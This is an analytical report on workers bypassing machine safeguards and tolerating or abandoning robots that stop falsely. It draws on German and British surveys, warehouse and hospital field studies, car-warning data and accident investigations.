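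A total of 940 people filled in the first questionnaire in 2004, many of them at the insurers' training centres. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were course participants from shop floors and management. On average, they estimated that people had permanently bypassed 14.1% of the protective devices on machines and temporarily bypassed another 22.7%. These averages add up to the 37% that later publications quote. The total was 32% among safety specialists employed by the firms and 38% among inspectors.

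Individual answers varied widely. For permanent bypass, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points, larger than the average. The standard error of the average was only half a point because there were about 900 answers, but the estimate could still be inaccurate if many respondents shared the same wrong impression.

The second questionnaire covered 202 actual cases. Inspectors filled it in when they found a bypassed safeguard on a stationary machine or when somebody at the firm pointed one out. Most of the machines were presses or computer-controlled machine tools, and five were robot installations. Of the machines with a known age, 58% dated from 1995 or later.

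Workers most often bypassed the switch that detects whether a guard door is closed. On many machines, a metal key screwed to the door slides into the switch when the door closes. A worker can unscrew the key and leave it in the switch, which lets the machine run with the door open. A bypass took 12 minutes on average. Many people had disabled a safeguard for one task, such as setting up, but in 69% of cases they left it disabled when the machine went back to automatic running.

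### Why 37% and 27% do not show a decline

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the results of a second survey, which its research institute, IFA, ran from 2020 to 2022. IFA recruited 839 people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media to fill in a five-minute questionnaire. Just under 70% were health and safety professionals. Participation was voluntary, so people who had seen a lot of bypass may have been more likely to respond.

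| | 2006 report | 2020–2022 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the percentage counts | Protective devices | Machines |
| Industry | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Questionnaires | 940 | 839 |
| Temporarily bypassed | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Permanently bypassed | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Total | 37% | 27% |

Summaries often confuse the share of machines with the share of protective devices. A press release on DGUV's website applies the 37% figure to all stationary industrial machines, while KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) correctly applies it to protective devices.

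The share of safeguards bypassed can differ greatly from the share of machines affected. Suppose a factory has 100 machines with four safeguards each, and workers have bypassed 148 of the 400 safeguards, or 37%. This could affect as few as 37 machines, if workers disabled all four safeguards on each, or as many as 100, if they spread the bypasses out.

The surveys also cover different industries. In wood and metal processing, the part of the newer survey closest to the 2006 report, respondents estimated that 39.6% of machines had a bypassed safeguard. The estimates were 22.4% for the chemical industry and 23.6% for the group comprising energy, textiles, electrical goods and media. The newer survey's overall figure may therefore be lower mainly because it includes industries with less bypass.

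When IFA asked about the trend, 57.3% of respondents said bypass had become less common over the past decade, and 18.5% said it had become more common. These general impressions may be right, but neither survey provides a measurement to check them against.

Bypass would matter even if all these percentages were far too high, because bypass in less than 1% of dangerous encounters can cancel the benefit of a much better sensor. However, the surveys count machines or devices rather than encounters, so 27% is not a valid input to the earlier break-even formula.

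### Injuries and tolerance by managers

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, links about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypass and cites the IFA survey. The published survey questions could not have produced that number. IFA asked whether bypass had ever led to an accident at the respondent's company, and 25.7% said it had, which does not show how many people are injured across the country each year. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* refers more cautiously to thousands of accidents a year. The 10,000 may come from a calculation that neither publication includes, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

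Just over half of the survey's respondents (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a bypass.

| | Managers tolerated bypass | Managers did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently bypassed safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident due to bypass | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports a statistically significant link between tolerance of bypass and its frequency, and concludes that managers are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are both easy to use and hard to bypass. Tolerance could well encourage bypass, but managers may also have more chances to notice bypass where it is common. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, respondents estimated that 37.1% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, compared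 with 23.1% in large firms, and managers in small firms were also more likely to know about it. IFA's published comparison does not separate the effect of tolerance from that of company size.

In about 60% of the 202 cases in the 2006 report, the firm tolerated the bypass of safeguards, and in 14% it expected operators to bypass them.

### What people gain from bypass

Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about why people bypass safeguards and sorted the 1,605 reasons they received.

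| Reason | Times mentioned | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving time or working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure to meet deadlines or targets | 226 | 14% |
| Not knowing, ignoring or underestimating the danger | 179 | 11% |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or safeguard | 177 | 11% |
| Making particular operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
| Making the work simpler or easier | 122 | 8% |
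| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

Pressure, production and saving time together make up 43% of the answers. But the answers are mostly experts' explanations of other people's behaviour, and somebody who disables a safeguard may give a different reason.

The 202 cases more closely reflect the experience of the people involved, and the main complaint in them was poor visibility. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly), respondents rated how much the safeguard blocked the view of the work at 2.6 on average. The average was 2.01 for slowing the work down and 1.98 for interrupting it.

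Operators also appeared to think bypass was fairly safe. On a six-point scale, they rated its danger at 2.53, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who work on a bypassed machine for a long time without an accident come to regard it as harmless. However, operators filled in this part of the questionnaire themselves in only 70 of the 202 cases. Inspectors completed it in 96, sometimes with the operator's help, and could enter their own guess if the operator was unavailable.

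People bypass safeguards mostly for work that interrupts normal production. In IFA's survey, 63.3% of respondents named clearing faults, 52.1% setting up and 51.1% repairs. Workers have also died while clearing faults on machines that had already stopped. In 68 of the 2006 cases, respondents estimated that clearing a fault with the safeguard in place would take an average of 59% longer.

Of 100 machines whose safeguards people had bypassed for automatic running, 60 had no safe way to do the manual work involved. The same was true of 63 of the 82 machines with bypasses for other tasks, such as setting up. The operators of these machines needed an operating mode that the manufacturer had left out, so fewer false stops would not have helped them.

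A British study, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, found similar problems with computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned it to find out why and how often operators defeat interlocks, which stop a machine from running while its guard is open. According to Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, the researchers used qualitative methods and a relatively small sample of small and medium-sized firms.

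Operators commonly defeated interlocks to set up the machine, test a new program, clear away metal shavings or remove rough edges from a part. Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded this as normal. The researchers sorted the influences on operators into three groups:

- **Predisposing influences** incline someone towards bypass, such as a belief that experienced workers don't need the guard.
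- **Enabling influences** make it possible, such as a spare key that fits the switch.
- **Reinforcing influences** encourage someone to do it again, such as praise for finishing early.

The examples in this list are illustrations rather than findings. The researchers suggest remedies including tougher guards that are still easy to see through and video cameras that show the work. HSE warns that the results may not apply to the whole British engineering industry, so the study is better evidence of why people bypass safeguards than of how common bypassing is.

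### Do false stops cause bypass?

False stops could fall under several reasons in the German table, including saving time, convenience and poor ergonomics. The closest item in the questionnaires is that the safeguard interrupts work, but this also covers justified stops, such as when an operator opens a guard door while a tool is spinning. The surveys therefore do not measure what share of bypass, if any, is due to false stops.

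Other publications link false stops to bypass but give no figures. *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014), an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, lists false switch actuation and unreliable switches among common excuses for bypass. *Checkliste Manipulation verhindern*, from the German accident insurer BGN, explains that bypass usually begins only when a safeguard, or how and how often it is actuated, interferes with running the machine. A scanner that keeps stopping a robot because of dust interferes in this way.

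However, the survey evidence suggests that people bypass scanners less often than movable guards. In IFA's survey, 45.4% of respondents said people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of protective devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive mats. The tables that DGUV publishes with the 2006 report list 279 bypassed safeguards, of which four were light barriers, one was a light curtain and none were laser scanners.

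Gerhard Dieterle and Manfred Koch of SICK argue in the report's chapter of comments from industry that people hardly ever bypass non-contact devices because these generally don't reduce productivity or get in the operator's way. SICK sells such devices, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is plausible, because a light curtain lets an operator reach into the machine without opening a door and reacts only when something crosses it.

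If that is the reason, a scanner that stops a robot twenty times a shift because of dust no longer has the advantage that protected it from bypass. The low figures may also be misleading. Apfeld and colleagues note that inspectors find visible tampering more easily than software changes, and a technician can shrink a scanner's protective field without touching the scanner. Only 4 of 126 descriptions of how people had bypassed a safeguard mentioned software. Nobody recorded how many laser scanners the firms had, so the absence of bypassed scanners is weak evidence of how often people bypass them.

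The surveys give good evidence that people bypass safeguards that obstruct their work. They support the narrower claim about false stops only indirectly, because a false stop is one kind of obstruction. A warehouse operator could test the narrower claim by checking whether technicians later shrank the protective fields more often in places where robots often stop falsely than in places where they rarely do. None of these surveys made that comparison.

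It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to fleets of mobile robots, because the risk falls on different people. A lathe operator who bypasses a safeguard saves time and takes much of the risk. In a warehouse, a technician can change a robot's settings from an office, and the people at risk are those who walk past the robot. Most of them would have no way of knowing about the bypass. Even among the German machine operators, only about a third said they told colleagues who used the same machine that they had bypassed its safeguard, and 5% did not know they were working on a bypassed machine.

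### Scoring the incentive to bypass

IFA offers a scheme for finding the reasons to bypass a safeguard before anyone acts on them. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) calls it an assessment matrix, and IFA now has a web application for this, MaSeM. For each task on the machine, the assessor asks whether people can do it with the safeguard working. If they can, the assessor considers what they would gain by bypassing it, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions. A task that is impossible without bypass creates the strongest incentive.

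Suppose a robot's scanner causes 20 false stops per shift at a dusty corner. An assessor could rate the scanner's drawbacks on the four-point scale from the 2006 questionnaire. The ratings below are invented, and MaSeM calculates the result in its own way.

| Task | Possible with the scanner active? | Slows the work | Interrupts the work | Adds walking | Incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
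| Driving past the corner | Yes, with 20 false stops | 4 | 4 | 3 | High |
| Moving a stuck robot | No, unless there is a manual mode | 4 | 4 | 2 | Very high |
| Cleaning the scanner window | Yes, with the robot switched off | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

The table suggests two remedies. Staff need an approved way to move a stuck robot, such as the joystick that Omron supplies. The site also needs to reduce dust at the corner, use a better scanner or route robots around the corner. Training people in the dangers of bypass would not change any score in the table.

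If each false stop takes roughly four minutes of somebody's time, the false stops at the corner take 80 minutes per shift. A bypass that takes 12 minutes, the average in the 2006 report, recovers that time after three stops. Cutting the false stops to two per shift would reduce the loss to eight minutes, but a permanent bypass would still recover the time during the second shift. The site therefore also has to make the settings hard to change and check whether anyone has changed them. The incentive to bypass is much weaker if the robot restarts by itself within a few seconds.

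A slower operating mode may also remove the reason for bypass. In *Anmerkungen zu den Ergebnissen der Studie aus Sicht der Industrie*, Bornemann, who worked for the machine-tool manufacturer DECKEL MAHO, describes a mode the company added for operators who need to watch the cutting process closely. Trained staff can use a key to run the machine with its guard open at reduced, monitored speeds, while functions such as the automatic tool changer stay off. Bornemann reports that bypass has almost disappeared on machines with this mode, but he gives no figures. He also concedes that the manufacturer cannot stop people from using the mode unnecessarily, and that it is riskier than the standard modes.

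### What manufacturers must do

Under European law, bypass is partly a design problem. The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. KANBrief argues that if a protective device obstructs a machine's operation, the manufacturer can foresee that somebody will bypass it.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Defeating of safeguards*, by a consultancy that advises manufacturers on European product rules, sets out the provisions that matter most for bypass:

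- Machinery must be safe even under foreseeable misuse.
- Guards and protective devices must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational."
- They must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible and, where possible, let people do maintenance without disabling them.
- Manufacturers must limit the need for operators to intervene, and make any remaining interventions easy and safe.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would create a hazard.

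The requirement to limit operator intervention is the one most relevant to false stops. It sets no maximum number of interventions, but a robot that needs a person to restart it after every cloud of dust is hard to reconcile with it. According to IBF Solutions, manufacturers who learn that customers regularly bypass a safeguard must also investigate the cause and, if necessary, act on it. A robot manufacturer could learn of bypassing sooner from fleet software than from a factory visit.

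DGUV states that machines with a high incentive for bypass count as unsafe, so companies must not operate them. By that standard, a robot with a scanner that detects every person could still be unsafe if the scanner stops the robot too often.

ISO 14119, the interlock standard, gives more detailed guidance. Its European predecessor, EN 1088, already required interlocks that people could not defeat by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw, a coin or a piece of sheet metal. IBF Solutions refers manufacturers to chapter 8 of the 2025 European edition of ISO 14119 for ways to make interlocks harder to defeat. The standard applies to a gate in a fence around a robot area, but not to the scanner on a robot, because the scanner is not a guard.

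KANBrief's three design principles can apply to both. The most important is to give people as little reason as possible to bypass the safeguard. The designer should then make bypass difficult, for instance with a coded key that fits only one switch. The control system should also check for signs of bypass, such as a guard door that apparently never opens during a shift or a scanner that detects nobody in a busy aisle.

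Dieterle and Koch warn against relying only on measures that make bypassing harder. If a safeguard still gets in the way of work, people may move the bypass from the guard door to the control cabinet, where others are less likely to see it. A password on a robot's protective field settings could similarly lead a frustrated technician to disable the scanner's signal somewhere else.

Manufacturers also need to check whether their own staff bypass safeguards. In IFA's survey, 21.3% of respondents knew of cases where a manufacturer's employees had done so while installing or servicing a machine. In 10 of the 202 cases in the 2006 report, the machine came with a means of bypassing its safeguards, such as a code or a key.

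## Field studies of workarounds and abandoned automation

The German surveys collected people's estimates of how often others bypass safeguards. Field researchers watch people at work or interview them there, so they can tell whether people live with a machine's repeated stops, work around them or abandon the machine. A workaround doesn't always disable a safeguard. If a worker pushes her cart down the next aisle because a robot has stopped in hers, the robot's scanner still protects everybody.

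No published study appears to have measured how often people bypass safeguards in warehouse robot fleets. The warehouse studies are small and mostly cover comfort, trust and productivity.

### Warehouse workers beside robots

In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper describe five small studies they did at Amazon while working for the company, which builds its own robots. The robots carry carts through areas where people also push carts. The robots' safety systems slowed or stopped them in these crowded areas, and some robots mistook the reflective floor for an object.

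One worker who saw a robot stop for no apparent reason took it as a sign that the robot had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. This is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect, and it could be just as dangerous, because a false stop shows that the brakes work but not that the robot can detect a person.

Most participants wanted the robots to move predictably, without jerks or sudden reversing. They generally felt comfortable near a robot unless they thought it might stop or back up quickly. Many of the walkways were only 1.2 to 1.8 m wide, and loaded carts take time to stop, so a robot that brakes hard in front of a cart could cause a collision. But most groups in one study asked for the robot to pause briefly when it detected somebody, so that they would know it had detected them.

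These workers tolerated the stops, but they may have had little choice. Fraune and Knepper note that people in a laboratory can stop using a robot they dislike, but a warehouse robot may stay if managers think it raises productivity. Tampering would also have been difficult during the tests of Proteus, one of the robots, because each had two human chaperones ready to stop it if it did something unexpected.

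One of the researchers also spent a shift moving carts in an area without robots. Workers there often chose the less busy route over the shortest one, and some made U-turns to avoid passing another cart. They might well avoid a stopped robot in the same way. Such detours would take extra time but wouldn't appear in the fleet's records.

In *Human Factors Influencing the Implementation of Cobots in High Volume Distribution Centres* (2021), an interview study from the Open Universiteit, managers at four Dutch distribution centres described open resistance to robots that help people collect goods for orders. One manager said certain people refused to work with the robot. The company kept its robots running, so this was abandonment by individuals.

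At one centre, staff reported that only a specially trained "key user" could move a robot. If a robot was in the way and no key user was around, it stayed there and work slowed down. Under IFA's scheme, this creates a strong incentive to bypass safeguards. The Dutch study doesn't mention anyone disabling a safeguard, but a manager might not know if someone had, or might not want to tell an interviewer.

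Workers also caused some stops on purpose by standing in front of a robot to see how it would react. Anyone checking the records could easily mistake these for false stops.

The Dutch study probably underestimates abandonment because it included only companies that had successfully introduced at least one type of robot. This excluded any company that tried one robot and sent it back. All four companies in the study had tested several types, and one manager said that a robot had not given the desired result.

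Early results from *From Implementation to Acceptance*, by Bosch, Caris and colleagues, suggest that bad experiences during a trial, or with earlier technology, can make workers sceptical of robots or lead them to reject robots completely. The researchers interviewed 20 employees of a logistics company in Belgium that had bought robots to move pallets into storage. Eight worked in a clothing warehouse that had tested the robots but not fully adopted them, and the other 12 worked in a chemicals warehouse and had only been introduced to the robots. The paper does not specify what went wrong, so the bad experiences may not have involved false stops. But a new robot probably stops most often in its first weeks, before anyone has adjusted its map and settings to the building, and that is also when workers form their first opinion of it.

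### How often robots stop or need help

Published counts of stops and interventions are rare and cover different events. Molina and colleagues counted how often the scanner slowed or stopped a forklift in the Swedish food warehouse. *ADAPT* (2025) counts human interventions for a self-driving forklift designed for construction sites, and *AutoInspect* (2024) counts them for a walking robot that inspects industrial sites. AutoStore's *Reliability* gives a breakdown rate for robots the company sells, which move bins on top of a storage grid.

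| Machine | Reported count | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forklift in a food warehouse | 11 to 16 scanner slowdowns or stops per hour | Researchers, mostly at universities, some at Bosch and Kollmorgen |
| ADAPT forklift on an outdoor test site | 4.8 human interventions per hour | The developers |
| AutoInspect robot at a research facility | 25 human interventions in 49 days | The developers |
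| AutoStore's grid robots | One failure in over 3,000 hours | The manufacturer |

The first row converts the per-minute medians for the three combinations of safety layers. Molina and colleagues did not sort the events by cause, so the share of false stops is unknown.

ADAPT gives more detail about causes. The forklift needed 25 interventions in 303 minutes of autonomous operation. More than two thirds came from its collision avoidance, which stops the forklift and holds it until a person confirms that the path is clear. Dust triggered some of these stops. Many others happened near the edge of the mapped area, where strict safety rules made the forklift stop for fixed obstacles and the boundary. People walked into its path only rarely.

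The forklift needed 5.9 interventions per hour in sunshine, 5.8 under cloud and 2.5 in rain. Its developers said dust and glare made sunny weather worse. The rainy figure is based on only about four interventions in an hour and a half, so a few chance events could have changed the ranking.

A site worker with no knowledge of the machine could clear most of these stops by looking down the path and pressing a button once. One failure of satellite positioning took 10 minutes to fix, and all the other manual work took 3 minutes in total. But the supervisor had a remote control at hand and only one forklift to watch. If each intervention took four minutes, as in the earlier example of one attendant and 200 robots, one attendant could handle only three of these forklifts.

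AutoInspect's intervention rate depends heavily on which hours are counted. Its developers classed 12 of the 25 interventions as minor and report a mean time of 78 hours between the other 13. But the robot spent only 13 hours on missions during the 49 days, so the 78 hours must include a lot of time between missions. Counting only mission time, the 13 more serious interventions occurred about once per hour. They also tended to cluster because one unresolved fault caused repeated failures, so an attendant can have two quiet weeks and then a very busy day.

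AutoStore's figure of 3,000 hours between failures looks far better, but a failure is a different event from a protective stop. People also normally stay off the grid, which removes the main reason for a mobile robot to stop. If the figure applies to each robot, a fleet of 200 would still have a failure about every 15 hours. AutoStore sells the robots, so it has an interest in reporting a high number.

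Exotec, another robot manufacturer, tells customers to track the average number of missions before an obstruction and the average number before a person has to step in. It publishes no values for either. If Exotec and its competitors released these figures with the causes of the stops, buyers could compare how often different robots need help.

*Implementation of Augmented Reality in Autonomous Warehouses* (2018) describes automated sites where the entire fleet has to halt before anybody enters the robots' area. People go in to repair a broken robot, fetch a few items by hand or reach a picking station in the middle of the floor. If 200 robots wait five minutes for one repair, the site loses almost 17 robot-hours. Stopping the robots near the repairer is justified, but most of the fleet may be far away. Staff therefore have a reason to put off repairs or go in without halting the fleet, though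 the paper doesn't report that anyone did either.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Iron-ore mines in Western Australia have used driverless haul trucks since 2008. The trucks stop when they detect an obstacle on the road, and staff may have to check the road before releasing them. A fallen rock can damage a truck, but a harmless bump or a cloud of dust can produce similar sensor readings.

False stops have different consequences in a mine than in a warehouse. Mines keep people on foot away from the trucks, so a needless stop mostly reduces production, and sending somebody to inspect the road puts a person where there would otherwise be none. The state's mining regulator publishes reports on serious incidents, which don't include harmless stops, so the reports can't be used to determine how often trucks stop falsely or whether staff release them without checking.

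### One delivery robot in two kinds of hospital ward

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a hospital delivery robot, based on observing and interviewing people at work. The robot drove through corridors, used the lifts and announced its arrival. Staff in the post-natal units made it part of their routine, while staff in the medical units resisted it.

They trace the difference to the patients. Post-natal units had fewer emergencies, and their staff had less to do at once. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, adds that the maintenance worker in the post-natal units did not have to transport patients and was always available to load linen onto the robot. In the medical units, staff had little tolerance for interruptions, and many felt that the robot required more effort than it saved. Busy, cluttered corridors also blocked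 its path and caused breakdowns.

In Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that quotes a press report on the research, a post-natal worker calls the robot "my buddy", while oncology staff call it extremely annoying. One complaint was that the robot could not judge whether it had come at a good time.

Both groups used the same robot, so its design alone cannot explain why only one accepted it. But the study does not fully separate the effect of stops from that of poor fit with the work. The medical units had less time for interruptions, and their crowded corridors also made stops more likely. The corridors may therefore explain part of the difference in opinion.

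A robot's delivery announcements interrupt staff by design, while a false stop interrupts them because of an error, but a nurse who has to leave a patient may not care about the difference. For warehouses, this suggests that the same number of requests for help will annoy people more at a busy packing table than in a quiet storage area.

Post-natal staff accepted the robot and often liked it. Resistance in the medical units could include complaining about the robot, ignoring its deliveries and avoiding it altogether, so it does not directly measure how often staff stopped using the robot. Mutlu and Forlizzi also studied only one hospital.

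### Which warnings drivers switch off

Studies of cars have much larger samples. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, has sent researchers to dealerships to check which safety systems are switched on in cars that owners bring in for servicing, so that the results don't rely on drivers' own accounts.

*Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (The Day, 2017) reports results for cars from nine manufacturers. IIHS repeated the study around Washington, DC, in 2023 with nearly 2,400 vehicles (*Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, IIHS). *Drivers embrace lane departure systems* (The Brake Report) and *IIHS Study* (AASHTO Journal) give figures for other systems.

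| System | On in the 2017 report | On in the 2023 check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Front crash prevention | 93% | 94% |
| Blind-spot monitoring | 99% | |
| Rear cross-traffic alert | 97% | |
| Driver monitoring | 90% | |
| Speed warning, visual only | | 70% |
| Speed warning with sound | | 14% |

Drivers are selective about which warnings they turn off. In 2017, nearly half the cars had lane departure warning off, while almost all had blind-spot monitoring on. Lane departure systems react when a car crosses a lane marking without signalling. ITS International explains that many drivers don't signal consistently, so a driver changing lanes on purpose may see the alert as a false alarm. The camera can also pick up shifted markings at roadworks.

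Another explanation is that some warnings are easier to switch off. In an earlier IIHS study of 184 Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on, but all but one had forward collision warning on. Drivers could switch off the lane warning with a button near the instrument panel, while switching off the collision warning was more complicated. The lower use of lane warning could therefore reflect annoyance, the easy off switch, or both.

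Before the 2023 check, manufacturers had made newer lane systems "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying," according to an IIHS comment in AASHTO Journal. The rise from 51% to 87% therefore doesn't show how much either change contributed. The cars also differed in age and make.

Speed warnings are better evidence that annoyance matters. Among cars equipped with each type, the share with the warning turned on was five times as high for visual warnings as for warnings with sound. Differences in makes and factory settings could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Speed warnings are also usually correct, because the driver is going too fast. People will apparently switch off even a correct warning if it irritates them enough, so they might still be tempted to disable the scanner on a robot that stops only for real obstacles.

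IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* describes a newer survey of nearly 3,500 owners, 87% of whom said they kept the driver attention monitor on for most or all trips. The few who had switched it off complained that its alerts were annoying and too frequent. Owners who ignore safety advice may be less willing to answer such a survey or to admit what they do, so the dealership checks are more reliable.

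Switching off a warning in a car is closer to abandonment than to bypass, because the manufacturer supplies the switch and the driver is usually allowed to use it. IIHS checked only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, so its figures leave out drivers who disable a system at the start of every trip because it always comes back on.

### Cars that brake for no reason

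A car's needless braking resembles a robot's false stop more closely than a false warning does, because in both cases the machine acts by itself. In February 2022, the American road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported that their cars had braked suddenly for no apparent reason, sometimes repeatedly on one trip. In the same month, NHTSA opened a similar investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints.

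That is one complaint for about every 1,200 Teslas and every 6,100 Hondas. These figures don't measure how often the cars braked needlessly, because most drivers never write to a regulator, and news coverage prompts others to do so. They also don't establish which make had the worse problem. Still, complaints from a small share of owners can be enough to start an investigation into a whole model range.

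A complaint about needless braking doesn't show whether the driver then switched the system off. The dealership checks suggest that few people do. Front crash prevention, which includes automatic braking in many cars, was on in 93% of cars in the first check and 94% in the second. But the checks did not single out cars that had braked falsely, and most drivers probably experience needless braking rarely or never. Someone whose car brakes hard on a motorway every week may be much more likely to switch the system off, especially since the driver behind could run into them.

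### Prejudice, job fears and cost

Some people reject robots before they have experienced a false stop. One Dutch manager described unprecedented resistance when people merely heard the word "robot". Another said that announcing automation caused turmoil, and the study discusses fear of losing jobs as a possible cause. The managers strongly rejected the idea that robots would take over jobs, but one conceded that a robot could become more attractive than a human worker in a weaker economy, so workers have good reason to take that possibility seriously.

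Better sensors won't remove this kind of resistance. The Dutch managers had more success when they prepared workers for the robots. One company set up an information corner, trained every operator and held monthly meetings, and its manager reported that workers used the robots correctly. Productivity still fell short of expectations, so the robots may not have been worth their cost even though workers accepted them.

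Cost is a separate reason for managers to abandon robots. The Dutch managers put the price of a robot at €40,000 to €90,000, and one said a company needs two or three shifts a day to earn it back. *Leveraging autonomous mobile robots for Industry 4.0 warehouses* (2023), a study of four companies that use such robots and six that provide them, notes that warehouse managers still struggle to integrate the robots into their operations.

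Frequent stops can make the cost problem worse. Suppose a robot costs €60,000, lasts five years and works 2,000 hours a year on one shift. Its purchase price comes to €6 per working hour, or €2 with three shifts. If an attendant costs €24 an hour and spends four minutes on each stop, one stop every 20 hours adds only 8 cents per working hour. Five stops an hour, roughly ADAPT's intervention rate, would add €8, which is more than the robot's hourly purchase price. A manager who then cancels the contract may record poor productivity as the reason, even though false stops caused most of it.

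A company could separate some of these causes by surveying workers about the robots before the robots arrive and again after a few months, then comparing the answers with the number of false stops in each area. If opinions fall mainly where false stops are most frequent, the stops are a likely cause. If opinions are equally low everywhere from the first day, job fears or prejudice are more plausible.

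## Accident investigations of single machines

Surveys and field studies show how people tolerate or bypass stops, but seldom how anyone gets hurt. Accident investigators reconstruct single events in far more detail, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Two of the four accidents described here happened at workplaces and two on public roads. In three of them, the machine had stopped and then moved again.

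### A forklift stopped by plastic wrap

In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in the warehouse of a water-bottling plant. *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (Washington State FACE Program, 2018) describes the accident. The plant's forklifts stopped when their safety sensors detected an obstacle, and an alarm sounded until a worker removed the obstacle.

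The obstacle was often a long strip of plastic that had torn off a pallet's wrapping and stuck to the forks. Employees said these strips frequently set off the alarms. Such halts are false stops because the plastic endangered nobody, even though the sensors correctly detected it.

The manufacturer's instructions were for workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The forklift would then stand still until somebody reset it. If workers didn't press the emergency stop, the forklift resumed work as soon as the obstacle was gone.

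On the day of the accident, an alarm went off, and soon afterwards another worker heard noises over the radio. He looked into the warehouse and saw the coordinator slumped over a forklift. The forklift then started moving again. The worker hurried over and pressed the emergency stop, but the coordinator died of his injuries.

Investigators believe the coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. The sensors did not cover the place where he was, so once the plastic was gone, they detected no obstacle, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. The investigators inferred this sequence, and they mark their report as based on preliminary data only.

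If they are right, the coordinator left out an extra step rather than bypassing a safeguard. The sensors were working, and the step must have seemed unnecessary beside a forklift that had already stopped. MiR tells its customers not to use the emergency stop for routine stops, but this manufacturer relied on it for every obstacle. Alarms were frequent, and workers had to press a button and reset the forklift each time they pulled off a scrap of plastic.

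The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. These might have led more workers to press the button, but they would not have reduced the amount of loose plastic or changed the automatic restart. Requiring a manual reset of the forklift after every obstacle would have added little delay, because somebody had to walk over to remove the plastic anyway. The reset button would have to be out of reach of anyone under the forks.

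### A sensor fault in a robot cell

Six months later, a robot arm fatally injured a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a Hyundai and Kia parts maker in Cusseta, Alabama. The fullest account is *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a 2023 decision by a judge at OSHRC, the commission that hears challenges to US workplace-safety citations.

Ajin's robots welded dashboards inside gated cells. Sensors detected whether a part was in place, but welding dust could stick to the sensors, and a worker then had to wipe them by hand. These were production sensors, not safety devices, but a fault in one could stop the machinery and lead workers to enter the cell.

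Ajin's written lockout procedure required workers to switch the robots to manual mode and open the rear gate, which deactivated the robots through an interlock. Everyone who entered then had to hang a personal padlock on the gate so that nobody could close it while they were inside.

On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine in one of the cells. A security camera recorded several employees, including two supervisors, entering through the front gate without hanging locks. About a minute later, the operator followed them in. She was standing about half a metre from her supervisor when a robot started up and crushed her against another machine. She died the next day.

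The supervisor testified that he had assumed the cell was locked out. He also conceded that the robot could not have started if anyone inside had hung a lock on the open gate. A rule that everyone must hang a lock is meant to provide several independent protections, but people who see others already inside may all assume the cell is locked out.

Clearing a sensor can signal a robot to move a part, so the repair itself may have started the robot. But the judge based the ruling on the missing locks, not on what triggered the movement.

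In this accident, unlike the forklift accident, people routinely left a safeguard unused. Over about 70 minutes, the camera recorded workers and supervisors going in and out of cells without locks, and the judge noted that none of them hesitated or checked whether a supervisor was watching. Ajin's managers had known about the problem for at least 20 months. A 2014 email to them described employees as "improperly locking out, not locking out or by-passing the lockout procedures."

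One operator estimated that replacing a robot's welding tips took three to four minutes with the lockout and one to two minutes without it. Another said she changed tips four or five times a day. These estimates suggest that an operator could save roughly 10 minutes a day by skipping the lockout, which fits the German survey evidence that people often bypass safeguards to save time.

Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* reports that the head of OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, blamed cost-cutting under high production targets from Hyundai and Kia. Ajin replied that safety had always been its guiding principle. OSHA was making a case against the company, so its statement is weaker evidence about motives than the operators' testimony.

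The case also shows why inspectors may underestimate bypass. An OSHA inspector visited the plant three months before the death and saw nobody skip the lockout. But a machine operator testified that word of the visit reached her building before the inspectors did, and that staff knew to be on their best behaviour.

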